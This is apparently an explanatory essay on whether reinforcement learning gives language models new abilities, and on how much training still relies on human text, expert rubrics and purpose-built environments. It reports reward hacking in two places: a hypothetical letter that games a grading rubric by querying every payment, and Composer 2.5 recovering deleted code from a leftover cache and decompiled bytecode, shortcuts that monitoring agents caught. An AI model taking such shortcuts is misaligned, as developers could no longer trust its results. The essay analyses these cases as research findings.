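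Narrowing isn't inevitable either. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and one, Reinforce++, nearly tripled pass@1 on the held-back problems while pass@256 stayed about half a point above the base model's. But no algorithm clearly raised pass@256, which is better evidence for elicitation than the crossings are. The algorithms also elicited poorly, since pass@1 after RL was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

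By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions solved considerably more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested, so it had gained abilities from R1's text. This result doesn't clearly favor human data, since R1 had acquired much of its skill in mathematics through RL.

Yue and colleagues suspect that pretraining both makes RL possible and limits it. In their view, pretraining steers the model towards sensible attempts, but attempts that depart from familiar patterns usually fail, so RL reinforces the familiar ones. They think agents that act, observe the result and revise their approach might escape this limit, and cite Silver and Sutton's essay in support. The models they tested, like R1-Zero, had no such interaction.

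### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A language model can do better than that by ruling out many numbers.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, the base model answered 25 such problems correctly and wrote at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On the AIME, it wrote a sound solution for five of six problems, not counting an ambiguous one. These samples are small. The crossings in programming are stronger evidence against guessing, because a lucky guess will hardly ever pass a whole set of tests.

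In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO recipe. They used both ordinary pass@k and a stricter measure that counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged each piece of reasoning several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but on the stricter measure the RL-trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

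The advantage was less clear on two easier tests, where the base model needed only a few tries, and RL did not improve results on Minerva. Wen and colleagues think this is because the training problems, all math problems with whole-number answers, were too unlike Minerva's.

They also explain how a reward for the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts reason soundly, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.439. Under GRPO, the average advantages are then

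- sound reasoning: (0.9 − 0.26) / 0.439 ≈ +1.46
- unsound reasoning: (0.1 − 0.26) / 0.439 ≈ −0.36

Reinforcement learning still makes an unsound attempt more probable when it happens to reach the right answer, but it makes most unsound attempts less probable. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails if a model often reaches right answers through unsound reasoning.

This reply to the elicitation view is weaker than it first appears. The calculation starts from a model that already reasons soundly in a fifth of its attempts. If it never did, there would be nothing to reinforce. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, reasoning on the AIME improved within 20 steps, which is very quick for an ability learned from scratch. The gap that remained at 1,024 attempts is better evidence for new ability, but it depends on the judge's accuracy. The judge had learned from DeepSeek-R1's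 solutions, so it may have favoured their thorough style and marked down terse solutions that a mathematician would accept. Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions on hard problems by hand and found them reliable, but a fallible judge has many chances to make mistakes over a thousand attempts per problem.

Other researchers replied that the RL had been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained for longer and, according to Wen and colleagues, found new patterns of reasoning, though they too acknowledged a loss in pass@k. They suspected that earlier experiments had often covered only one subject and stopped before the models could explore enough. Wen and colleagues also cite a team at NVIDIA whose RL-trained model kept its lead at up to 1,024 attempts, especially on recent programming problems, so crossings are common but not universal.

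### New combinations of old skills

A basic weakness of experiments with real mathematics is that nobody outside the developers knows what text the base model was trained on. Yuan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing the skills. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), they first trained models on individual functions such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). If f doubles a number and g adds three, for example, f(g(5)) is 16. After RL, the models could work out combinations they had not been trained on and could apply what they had learned to new settings.

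This is among the clearest evidence that RL can add an ability, because the researchers knew what the models had learned before RL. The addition is modest, since the models had already learned both parts from examples. But much useful novelty comes from combining known parts. A mathematician who proves a new theorem mostly chooses known results and puts them in a new order.

Other teams have had less success. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on two separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, yet the models nearly always failed at problems that required both. Accuracy also mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of strategy. One likely reason the models failed to combine the skills is that they had never been rewarded for doing so. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. RL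 on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills helped much less with combined tasks.

Rewarding a model for combining skills isn't always enough to teach it to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Models that had first imitated some two-part examples learned through RL to solve chains of three to five parts. Models that knew every kind of calculation but had seen no chains did not improve at all, which the paper acknowledges is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. The difficulty of the chains could explain the discrepancy, because a model that has never linked two calculations will rarely get a three-part chain right, and GRPO provides no learning signal when all attempts fail.

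*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reserved about 90,000 tasks that combine skills for RL and varied what the model imitated beforehand. About 18,000 examples of the separate skills prepared the model well for RL, while the same number of combined examples did not. It is hard to tell from these experiments which examples a model needs first, but in all of them RL worked only after the model had learned the components from examples.

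### Rewards that contain no information

If a model improves with rewards that have nothing to do with whether its answers are right, the rewards can't have taught it to solve the problems. Shao and colleagues found this kind of improvement in June 2025 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1. The model even improved when it was rewarded for wrong answers.

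One explanation for why random rewards improved Qwen's results, even though they push every kind of answer up as often as down, is a safety limit called clipping, which restricts how far an update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards may therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen this was a style of reasoning that resembles computer code, and it happened to work well. But *Checking the Checkers* also cites researchers who calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains.

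Another explanation is memorization. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1, so much of the test was apparently in its training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning. Part of the improvement may also come from the choice of prompt. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's mathematical models are very sensitive to the wording of instructions, so an unsuitable prompt can lower the baseline score and make the gain look larger.

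The result doesn't extend to RL in general. Llama and OLMo 2, another open model, improved little with random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's own gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. On a clean test, only correct rewards brought stable gains. Shao and colleagues did establish that improvement on an old test, especially with Qwen, is poor evidence that RL taught a model anything.

This affects both sides of the dispute. Most of the comparisons by Yue and colleagues also used Qwen2.5, and several used old tests. If a base model has memorised some answers, it will produce them within 256 attempts, and its pass@256 will exaggerate what it can work out. This objection applies less to their programming results, since one test used problems published between August 2024 and January 2025.

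*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure how much ability is dormant in a model. Because these rewards contain no information about correctness, any skill that appears during training must come from the model and its instructions. In one experiment, the problems were strings of random tokens. The result differed sharply depending on whether the model was also told to solve a mathematics problem, so a prompt alone can trigger part of what looks like learning.

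### Thirteen numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) limited how much RL could change the model, rather than what it rewarded. The method keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction to them. This correction combines fixed random patterns, and training adjusts only how strongly each pattern contributes. The correction affects many weights, but 13 numbers (26 bytes) determine all of it.

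RL that trained only 13 numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Ordinary RL, which can change all 7.6 billion parameters, raised it to 55.2%. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two thirds of ordinary RL's improvement, and training 196 produced 87% of it. The best-known result, 91% on GSM8K, is harder to interpret because the paper gives the model's score before this training as 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table. Imitation needed 100 to 1,000 times as many numbers as RL to reach the same performance.

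A mathematics course is far too large to fit into 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues suggest, as one theory, that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. This theory fits well with both the elicitation view and the small amount of information in a pass-or-fail reward.

A small correction can still make a large difference to what a model can do. "Apply f to the result of g" is a very short instruction, but a model that could compute both functions and had never combined them would gain a lot from it. Tiny corrections also weren't always enough. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a correction of 196 numbers brought only 29% of the improvement from full training, and its score on the 2024 AIME reached 20%, compared with 40% after full training. Llama needed roughly ten times as many numbers as Qwen for the same performance, which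 may again reflect the text Qwen was trained on. All the tests were mathematical, and Morris and colleagues make no claim about other fields.

### How pretraining limits what RL can add

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all of their models' training data. They pretrained small models of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. An attempt counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

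On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as expected if RL only brings out existing abilities. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. RL on problems that were much too easy or much too hard didn't have this effect.

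Zhang and colleagues use this to reconcile the earlier studies. In their view, Yue and colleagues found no new abilities because they tested standard mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers thoroughly. ProRL and Yuan's experiment showed large gains because they included artificial tasks that pretraining had barely covered. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from models that were thousands of times smaller than current ones and had been trained only on arithmetic stories. It also fits the GSM8K results better than those on the AIME, where some problems were hard for the base model and RL still didn't add any to the list of those it could solve, perhaps because the practice problems were too easy.

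In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues posed the same kinds of problem in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. In pretraining, the models saw problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, but only the simplest ones in the other. When these simple examples made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, RL failed to carry the models' skill over to the second setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

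Zhang and colleagues also split a fixed amount of computation between RL and mid-training on text. On the hardest problems, a mixture outperformed RL alone by 10.8%. Mid-training may also be why Qwen responds to RL so much better than Llama. They cite a study in which Llama, after extra training on structured reasoning, did about as well with RL as Qwen.

In the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor measured this dependence in Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open coding model that people might use. Cursor gave three copies different amounts of further pretraining on code, then the same short imitation stage and the same RL. The better a copy had become at predicting the next token in Cursor's codebase, the more reward it earned after a fixed number of RL steps. Three copies of one model are a small sample, but the result agrees with the findings of Zhang and colleagues. Cursor also made continued pretraining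 a major stage of Composer 2.

Base models with the same accuracy may gain different amounts from RL. *Primitives and Paths* reports that Gandhi and colleagues found self-improvement went better in models that already checked their steps, backtracked, set themselves subgoals and reasoned backwards from the goal. It also reports that Qin and colleagues found RL mainly made models carry out familiar methods more reliably. The models planned badly on unfamiliar problems, and RL did little to improve their planning.

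### A larger model that acts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters that wrote an answer and received a score. Composer 2 is much closer to what Yue and colleagues hoped for, because Cursor trained it as an agent with tools and its base model, Kimi K2.5, has about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for each token.

Cursor found that average performance and the best result out of several attempts both rose throughout RL on tasks it had kept out of training. The company knew of the crossings in earlier studies and concludes that its RL did more than redistribute probability among solutions the model already had.

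Several differences could explain the outcome. Cursor's agent received feedback from its tools during each attempt, the model was larger, and the tasks were more varied. Cursor also never trained on the same task twice, whereas Yue and colleagues' model went through its problems about 29 times. The report doesn't separate these causes or compare the two models at hundreds of attempts per task, where the curves could still cross. Cursor is also reporting on its own product, partly using its own benchmark. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that findings from small models and mathematics problems hold for large agents.

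### What "already there" can mean

A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so in that sense the base model already contains every possible solution and every possible mistake. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, but reply that their base models needed no more than 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is practical for a researcher to run. That limit is reasonable, but it means that whether an ability counts as "already there" depends on how many attempts are allowed. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a better than even chance of solving it within 14 attempts, while one that solves it one time in a million would need almost 700,000 attempts for an even chance.

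The budget matters most for long tasks. Suppose an agent has to make 200 independent decisions in a row and fails if any of them is wrong. If it gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If RL raises its accuracy on each decision to 99%, it completes the task 13% of the time. It is correct to say both that RL made a common choice slightly more common at each step and that the agent learned to do a task it couldn't do before. Much of the dispute comes from treating these descriptions as incompatible.

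Saying that a model had an ability before reinforcement learning is informative when a few dozen attempts by the base model would have revealed it, or when training with random rewards brings it out. If the base model fails a thousand times and the RL-trained model then succeeds with sound reasoning, the claim explains nothing, because it would be equally true of any ability. An untrained Go program, for example, can make every legal move and so has some tiny chance of playing a perfect game, but it would be odd to say that AlphaZero could already play before it trained.

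RL could not have taught the 200-decision task directly, though, because almost every attempt would have failed and earned no reward. Training would have had to start with tasks of perhaps 20 decisions, which the agent completes 12% of the time, and move to longer ones as the agent improved. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which developers regularly retest a model on their stock of problems and train it on those it has only just begun to solve.

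## What do people still supply?

The approach Zhang and colleagues recommend requires a large stock of problems. People wrote many of the problems now in use and most of the text that prepared models to attempt them. People also rank answers, set grading standards, and build the simulated websites and offices where agents practise. The strongest argument that human data still dominates relies on all these contributions combined, although some leave far more of the learning to the model than others.

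### The text

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of each general-purpose model's training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest range on the official form. The sources include pages from OpenAI's own crawler and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI also obtained private datasets from third parties, and it has partnerships that may include access to unpublished archives. Depending on users' settings, it may train on their conversations with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. It worked with "experienced professionals" to create data that represents real office work.

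Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, gives the same range for text and lists Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, licensed data and private datasets. Anthropic also acquired physical texts, and it may use data from its employees' work with unreleased models. The company trains on users' chats and coding sessions if they send feedback or otherwise allow it.

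These documents show that developers still want new human text, but they don't show how much of the training data it makes up. The top range has no upper limit, and the companies don't say how many tokens came from each source. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, complains in its assessment *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's summaries are mostly high-level. Anthropic's system card for another of its 2026 models, *Claude Fable 5*, is even briefer. It mentions public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

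Google has been no more specific. In the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the company answers a question about how it acquires data by saying it uses "most of these industry methods". The center gave that answer a score of 0.

The European form also makes human data much easier to notice than experience. It has sections for public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else, but none for the attempts a model makes during RL. Under synthetic data, OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and refers to some specialised models, but doesn't mention Astra's own attempts. Anthropic mentions RL only as a use for prompts and preference data. Readers can't tell from either document even roughly how much of the computation went to RL.

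### Tokens at each stage

Developers of open models publish more about their training data. NVIDIA (2026) reports training Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a fairly small model, on more than 20 trillion tokens. Solar Open 2 was trained on roughly 12 trillion tokens, which its developer breaks down by stage. The final 0.9 trillion, less than 8% of the total, introduced reasoning and agent data, and only some of that text can have recorded interaction with an environment. Instella-MoE's specialised mid-training used 100 billion tokens, or 1.4% of its training text.

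RL adds few tokens compared with pretraining. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. If the average attempt ran to 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, the model generated 53 billion tokens, or about 0.36% of the 14.8 trillion used in pretraining.

Yet RL took 3.75% as much GPU time as pretraining, so on this guess each RL token took about ten times as much GPU time as a pretraining token. The ratio of human text to RL is therefore about ten times higher when measured in tokens than in GPU-hours. For Composer 2.5, human text could even account for most of the tokens but less than half of the GPU-hours, since further pretraining and RL used 85% of the computation.

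Synthetic text complicates the comparison further. Developers may train on much less synthetic text than they report generating. NVIDIA, for example, used only a small selection of its synthetic text in Indian languages to train its Super model. OpenAI says it uses specialised models to add examples in languages, subjects and formats where data is scarce, but does not say how many.

A falling share of human-written training text would not be evidence that experience is replacing human data. If a developer used a model to rewrite half of its web pages more clearly, that share would fall by half, but a model trained on those pages would learn from no more experience than before.

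Pretraining text is the strongest argument against the "dominant" reading. Developers still collect it on an enormous scale, and RL works much better on a model that has learned well from it. But nearly every developer uses this kind of text, so it explains less of the difference between models.

### Whose preferences?

Leading models are still trained partly on human preferences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data among the post-training data, and so does Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. Anthropic used preference data in the reinforcement learning for Claude Opus 5, though it doesn't say whether people or models expressed the preferences.

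That omission matters because "preference data" no longer necessarily comes from human raters. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 provided the preferences used to train R1's reward model for helpfulness.

An AI judge can also apply principles people have written, an approach Anthropic named constitutional AI. Suppose one principle is "prefer the answer that makes clear what is uncertain". A user asks when a small village got its first post office. One answer confidently gives a date, and the other gives a likely decade with a warning that the records are incomplete. Given the principle and both answers, the judge picks the second. Developers can repeat this for 100,000 pairs without anyone reading them, then train a reward model on the results as they would on human rankings.

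People contribute far less work when an AI judge replaces human raters, perhaps a few pages of principles where OpenAI's contractors once ranked answers to 33,000 prompts. But the reward still isn't grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, because nobody finds out whether the date was right or whether the answer helped the user. The judge also has to interpret the principle, and if it learned from human ratings that people like confident answers, it may still choose the first answer.

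OpenAI may have gone further with Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, which was a first for its models. If "supervising" means scoring answers, AI judges now do much of the scoring at one of the largest laboratories. But it could also mean watching for misbehaviour or technical faults during training, which would not change where the rewards come from.

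Human preferences matter more for some tasks than for others. The last stage of R1's training, which combined preferences with checkable rewards, improved its responses to open-ended requests far more than its performance in competition mathematics. Preferences still shape how a model talks to people, but they explain little of the recent progress in mathematics.

### An accountant writes a task

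Expert work has changed more than either of these. SemiAnalysis reports that software engineers build an environment, while contractors from the relevant profession, such as doctors or lawyers, decide what should happen in it. The contractors design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to reward the model, and some also grade its answers. Their contracts usually last at least three months.

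In an invented example, an accountant sets a task about a bakery that thinks it has overpaid its suppliers. She prepares 40 invoices and a bank statement and hides three mistakes in them. The bakery paid a $1,850 flour bill twice, paid $2,970 on a repair bill of $2,790, and made a $600 payment that has no invoice. The model has to read the files and write a letter to the owner.

The accountant then writes a reference answer. The bakery should ask for $2,030 back ($1,850 for the flour and $180 for the repair), and it should look for the missing invoice before doing anything about the $600. Many letters could say this well, so a program can't simply compare the model's letter with hers. She therefore writes a rubric:

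| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Finds the double payment of $1,850 | 3 |
| Finds the overpayment of $180 | 2 |
| Reports the $600 payment as unexplained, without calling it fraud | 2 |
| Advises the owner to ask for exactly $2,030 | 2 |
| Is clear to someone who knows no accounting | 1 |

The model attempts the task four times, and another model grades the letters. The first letter gets everything right but is confusing, so it earns 9 points. The second is clear but misses the overpayment and the total, so it earns 6. The third is clear but finds only the double payment, and earns 4. The fourth is clear but finds nothing, and earns 1. The mean is 5, so the variant of GRPO that only subtracts the mean gives the letters advantages of +4, +1, −1 and −4.

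If the accountant had accepted only a perfect letter, all four attempts would have failed and the model would have learned nothing. With a rubric, a model can start learning from a task before it can complete it.

Rubrics are harder to write than they look. A model could write a letter that queries all 40 payments and so catches all three mistakes. If the letter were clear and did not mention fraud, it could earn 8 points, more than every honest attempt except the best. To prevent this, the accountant could deduct a point for each correct payment the letter queries. Much of an expert's value is in knowing which bad answers look good, because a model in training will try many of them.

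SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2026 that people still produced most rubrics, many of them through the contractor firm Mercor. A few companies were trying to have models write rubrics, and the analysts saw considerable promise in this, but the laboratories were still focusing on human-written ones. Alex Ratner, chief executive of Snorkel AI, another supplier, says in Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* that at his company experts devise the scenarios, tasks and rubrics while AI does much of the checking.

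The accountant doesn't write a worked answer for the model, as OpenAI's contractors did for GPT-3, so it has to find a way to compare the invoices with the bank statement by trial and error. But she decides in advance what a good letter contains. A grounded reward would depend on whether the suppliers returned the money, and it might show that a friendly letter works better than a correct one. In Silver and Sutton's terms, the model's behaviour in this task belongs to the era of experience, but it is still judged by a standard from the era of human data.

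### What expertise costs

Laboratories don't appear to publish what they spend on expert data, so their suppliers' revenue is the nearest available measure. Most of the recent figures are annualised, meaning they project a recent period's revenue over a full year.

The best-documented supplier is Mercor, which began as a recruitment company and now finds professionals to train and test models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"; 茄子, 2026) cites a report by The Information, based on a financial document, that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that develop foundation models. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

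| Supplier | Revenue | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | Financial document, reported by The Information |
| Mercor | $2 billion, annualised | Mid-2026 | Statement by its chief executive |
| Surge AI | Close to $1 billion, annualised | January 2026 | Estimate by SemiAnalysis |
| Snorkel AI | Over $350 million, annualised | September 2026 | Company's own figure |
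| Scale AI | Over $1.4 billion | 2024 | Estimate by SemiAnalysis |

Some of this growth came from work that Scale AI lost. After Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion in June 2025, several other laboratories mostly stopped using it, because they didn't want Meta to learn which data they were buying. Mercor and Surge were among the firms that could take over the work. Total spending on human data has therefore probably grown more slowly than Mercor's revenue.

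The annualised figures also make fast-growing companies look larger. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* quotes Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, as saying that the annualised figure had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in four months. That is possible, but he was looking for investors at the time. The $614 million is better evidence of what customers had paid.

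Even so, many people must be doing this work. Outlook Business reports that Mercor, which is only one supplier, pays contractors more than $4 million a day. At an assumed $100 an hour, that buys 40,000 hours of work, or eight hours each from 5,000 people.

The amount looks much smaller next to the cost of computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The annualised revenues of Mercor, Surge and Snorkel total about $3.4 billion, less than a tenth as much, and those companies serve many customers. The comparison is rough because the $40 billion includes the cost of running models for users, while the $3.4 billion leaves out other suppliers and people whom laboratories hire directly. But these differences could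 not easily account for such a large gap.

The experts may still limit progress even though they cost little. If a laboratory had unlimited computing power but no good legal tasks, more attempts would do little to make its model a better lawyer.

The suppliers naturally emphasise this. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) argues that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. He made this argument while announcing that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, which depends on that demand. Ratner, who has the same interest, told Reuters that all the data of value to laboratories would have "some human input in the foreseeable future". One line written by one person in a rubric would satisfy that claim. He added that all of this data would also have to use synthetic and automated methods.

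The companies' own operations support the second half of Ratner's statement. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. Contractors' pay is a separate and much larger cost, but Mercor evidently relies heavily on AI models to provide the human expertise it sells.

According to 茄子, Mercor also forecasts that laboratories' share of its revenue will fall from 91% to less than a third by 2030, as banks and other large companies pay for help in training and testing their own models. That share could fall even if laboratories never buy less, because the other companies could buy much more, so we can infer little from the forecast about how long the most capable models will need experts.

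### Websites at $20,000 each

People also build most of the environments in which agents practise. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling them in January 2026. Nearly all were new, with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers.

Some suppliers hire developers to copy the pages of a service such as DoorDash or Uber Eats, and a laboratory then trains agents to place orders on the copy. A copied site often costs about $20,000, and SemiAnalysis writes that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. At that price, three hundred would have cost $6 million, far less than companies that supply experts earn.

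More elaborate environments imitate programs such as Slack, Gmail or Salesforce, and developers can connect several of them. In one kind of task, an agent starts writing software and halfway through gets a message on the imitation Slack asking it to change a feature. This is closer to Silver and Sutton's idea of grounded action than a mathematics problem is, because the agent has to respond to something that happens while it works. But people still decided beforehand that the message would arrive and what a good response would be.

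Coding environments are in the greatest demand, and people did most of the work for many of them years earlier, for other reasons. SemiAnalysis gives the example of SWE-rebench, a collection of tasks made from pull requests, which are changes that programmers have proposed to a codebase. About 450,000 pull requests yielded 21,336 usable tasks. As with DeepSeek's tasks from GitHub, a model set up the software, but programmers had supplied the bug, the fix and the tests.

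Private code is especially valuable because rival laboratories can't use it. SemiAnalysis believes that some buyers have acquired failed startups just to turn their code into environments. If so, those startups' programmers have supplied training tasks without intending to.

SemiAnalysis thinks Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and wants many vendors to compete so that prices fall. It believes OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall, and is building its own team to avoid paying vendors' margins. Google already owns programs such as Docs and Sheets, so it doesn't need to copy them. The laboratories have not confirmed these estimates.

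Environments are also becoming part of the trade in expertise. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that designs them. Mercor's chief executive had earlier invested in Deeptune (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*), so the price isn't a reliable sign of what environments are worth. But the purchase makes sense as protection for Mercor's business. 茄子 writes that some researchers expect laboratories to come to prefer environments to human feedback in certain fields. If that happens, Mercor can sell them environments instead.

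### Is the spending part of the shift?

Scale AI gave an early answer in its reply to Silver and Sutton's essay, arguing that human data was changing its "form factor" and moving towards interactive environments rather than coming to an end. Scale sells both data and environments, so it had a commercial interest in this claim, but the tasks and rubrics that laboratories now buy fit the claim well.

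A model can learn more from a task than from a worked example. The example shows one way to solve a problem, whereas R1-Zero made between 25 and 66 attempts at each of its problems on average, depending on which of DeepSeek's two figures for the size of the dataset is right. A laboratory can also reuse an environment for its next model. SemiAnalysis describes the copied websites as one-time purchases, so one payment of $20,000 can produce experience for several models. SemiAnalysis also says that laboratories keep the records of earlier attempts and use them in mid-training.

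This is roughly what Silver and Sutton had in mind when they wrote that a small amount of human data could enable a large amount of autonomous learning. Rising spending on experts is consistent with their view, because the faster models learn from experience, the sooner they exhaust their tasks and the more new ones their developers need. Laboratories would have little reason to buy rubrics if they had given up on RL.

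But the amounts are hard to call small, and the instructions are much more detailed than the simple fitness goal in Silver and Sutton's example. The accountant needed five criteria and a penalty for false alarms to define success for one letter about a bakery. Writing such rubrics for thousands of tasks in hundreds of occupations would put a great deal of human judgement into a model, even if the model never copied a human-written sentence.

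The answer also depends on what the money buys. SemiAnalysis reports that contractors still write complete solutions with explanations, as well as tasks and rubrics. OpenAI's reference to data from experienced professionals could mean either. If most of the money goes on solutions for models to imitate, the spending is evidence against the shift, because companies are buying the same kind of data as in 2022 from better-qualified people. If most of it goes on tasks, the spending is part of the shift. Neither the laboratories nor their suppliers appear to have published how the money is divided, so the growth in total spending can't show whether the shift has begun.

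This uncertainty hardly matters for the "begun" reading, since experience can contribute something even when people set every task. It matters more for the "dominant" reading, where the answer may vary by field. In programming, people often supply a fault and some tests, and the agent finds out what its changes do by running the code. In law, medicine or accounting, people usually supply the standard as well, and the agent learns to meet it without finding out whether the advice would have worked. These rubrics are furthest from the "full" reading, which requires grounded rewards.

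Spending on tasks would be more informative if it fell. If a laboratory stopped buying tasks and its models kept improving at the same rate through practice, people would be contributing to those improvements mostly through the text and tasks the laboratory already had. That could happen only if the models, or programs built around them, took over finding new problems and recognising good solutions.

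## Can models make their own tasks and learn without human examples?

Models already write many of the tasks developers train them on. They usually start from code, web pages or databases that people produced, but some researchers have tried to do without most of that material. The less human material the models start from, the harder it is to ensure that a task has a solution and that the model learns anything from practising on it.

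### Tasks that come with a check

The three-day trip from Hangzhou is one of 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments that an agent built for *DeepSeek-V3.2*. DeepSeek gave the agent a category, such as travel planning, along with a command line and a search tool. The agent collected data from the internet, stored it in a database and wrote tools for querying it, such as a function that lists every hotel in a city. It then proposed an easy task and wrote two programs, one to solve it and one to check the solution. The solving program could use the tools but not read the database directly, so a working solution showed that the tools were sufficient. If the solution failed the check, the agent revised one of the programs until the solution passed. It then made the task harder and repeated the process, adding tools where necessary.

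Two programs written by the same agent can agree and both be wrong. If the agent forgot the rule against repeating restaurants when it wrote the checker, a plan with the same restaurant every day would pass. DeepSeek dropped the tasks that its model never solved, which removes impossible tasks but not tasks whose checker misses a rule.

The tasks are difficult, though. On a sample of 50 tasks, the model that built them succeeded only 12% of the time, and the best proprietary models reached 62%. A model can create tasks that it mostly fails because checking a travel plan is much easier than finding one.

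DeepSeek used a different check for its search questions. One agent researched an obscure topic on the web and wrote a question with an answer. Several other agents then tried to answer the question. Another agent looked up all the answers and kept the question only if the first agent's answer was right and all the others were wrong.

Composer 2.5 came to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as training continued. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one method, an agent takes a working codebase with many tests and deletes a feature while keeping the rest of the program working. The model in training then has to write the feature again.

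Suppose the program is a calendar and the agent removes the code for repeating events. The tests for that feature passed before the deletion and fail after it, and the model earns its reward by making them pass again. The original code is already a solution, so nobody has to write one. But the method works only if programmers have already written a working calendar.

A deleted feature can also leave traces. In one case, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache from a type-checking program, worked out its format and recovered part of a deleted function's definition. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the form in which Java programs run, to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. Cursor found these shortcuts with monitoring agents. The tests check only whether the feature works, so they would not have revealed the shortcuts.

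### Learning from actions that nobody scores

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and many useful environments don't provide one. For example, a website may accept a form without showing whether the agent filled in every field correctly. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore trained agents on what happened after their actions, without scoring the results.

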